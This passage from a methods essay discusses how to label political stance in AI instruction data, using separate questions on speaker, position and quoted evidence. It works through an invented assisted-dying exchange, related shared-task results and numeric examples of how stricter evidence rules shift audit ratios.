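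For instruction data, it makes sense to replace the single stance question with six questions and answer them separately for the user and the assistant. In an invented record, a user writes, "Legalise assisted dying now! Cowardly ministers have let dying people suffer for long enough. What does this bill even say?" The assistant answers, "The bill would let terminally ill adults ask a doctor to help them die. Two doctors would have to confirm each request, and Parliament will debate the bill in March."

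| Question | User's request | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the subject present? | yes | yes |
| Who is speaking? | the user, for themselves | the assistant, for itself |
| Is a position taken on the target? | yes, stated | no |
| Which position? | for | – |
| Which words show it? | "Legalise assisted dying now!" | – |
| What is the tone? | angry | calm |

An annotator asked a single question about the whole record could answer "for" because the user supports legalisation, "against" because the user sounds angry, or "neither" because the answer only describes a bill. An audit that recorded "for" would suggest that the record trains a model to support legalisation, when it mainly trains it to describe the bill calmly.

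Asking who is speaking matters more in a role-play or a summary, where the answer might be "the bishop" or "the campaign group". For value labels, the researcher can first ask whether the text refers to the value, and then whether it promotes the value or works against it.

Asking the model to quote the words that show the position also makes some errors easy to find. A program can check that the quoted words occur in the assistant's answer. If they come from the user's request, the model has labelled the wrong speaker. But the program can't check whether the words express a position. A model could quote "let terminally ill adults ask a doctor to help them die" as evidence that the assistant supports an assisted dying bill, when the words only describe the bill. A person would have to catch that error.

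More questions also mean more chances for error. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of three questions (who is speaking, whether they take a position and which one), and the errors are independent, it will get all three right only 86% of the time. Separate prompts would also multiply the computation needed, while with one prompt for all six questions, an initial misreading of the text might affect every answer.

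### Do separate questions improve the labels?

A limited search found no experiment on instruction data that compares asking separate questions with asking a single one. Two studies use related schemes on similar material, but neither tried a single-question prompt for comparison. Chalkidis had language models label a user request's topic and intent, and then choose from stance options written for that topic. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) has a model label answers as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear, and list their main claims. The researchers checked 500 of these labels informally and report good agreement, but give no statistics.

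In the SSR results, learning intermediate steps raised BERT's score on replaced targets from 47.1 to 59.7, which suggests that the steps help a model detect when a text isn't about the target. These results are for trained encoders on tweets, so they don't show that a prompted language model would benefit.

Several systems in the Arabic competition used evidence or intermediate steps, with mixed results. The SRK AI Lab team had several language models label each tweet, then GPT-5.5 review the labels against evidence in the text. Its system came third on the unrelated targets and eighth on women driving, where its F1 on "none" works out at 0.18. The Tarjih team had a language model write the best argument for each possible label and a second model judge how well each argument fitted the tweet. Its system came 15th of 21 on women driving, slightly below the plain Qwen 2.5 baseline. Both systems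 differed from the others in many ways, so their rankings don't isolate the effect of these steps.

One team compared prompting methods directly and found that simple prompts worked better than step-by-step reasoning or detailed guidance. Niu and Zhang also found that more elaborate prompts did not beat a plain one. The best evidence for more explicit instructions is still the counterspeech experiment, in which explaining the difference between using and mentioning a phrase removed most of GPT-4's errors on replies to hate speech.

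Competition scores can also depend on information that an auditor wouldn't have. For the unrelated targets, Alamr and colleagues entered a system that adjusted its labels to match the published number of tweets in each class. An auditor can't do this, because those numbers are what the auditor is trying to find.

### Stricter rules miss implied positions

Requiring quoted evidence should reduce topic leakage, but it will also miss implied positions. Albalawi and colleagues describe tweets that oppose electric cars by discussing the power grid or battery prices, without mentioning the cars. A strict annotator would label many of these "none". Instruction data probably contains subtler cases, such as an answer that lists five risks of a policy and one benefit, where no single phrase shows the position.

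The value of a stricter rule depends on how common mention-only texts are. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 texts took each side, and the audit reported 2.3 left-wing texts for every right-wing one. Suppose an evidence rule cuts both leakage rates to a fifth but lowers recall from 80% to 60%. The audit would then report 900 left-wing texts and 640 right-wing ones, a ratio of 1.4. The classifier would miss twice as many real positions, but the reported ratio would be much closer to the true ratio of 1.

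This works only if the rule misses texts from both sides about equally often. If right-wing texts imply their positions more often and their recall falls to 40%, the audit would report only 440 of them, and the ratio would return to 2.0, this time because of uneven recall. A strict rule is also risky when comparing the answers in a preference pair, where any difference in position is likely to be slight. Finding no difference could just mean that neither answer states its position openly.

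It therefore seems best to record stated and implied positions separately and report results with and without the implied ones. If the ratio is 1.4 for stated positions and 2.3 when implied ones are included, the larger figure depends on how the annotator interpreted the less explicit texts. People should check a sample of those texts first, along with some labelled "neither", which may include positions the annotator missed.
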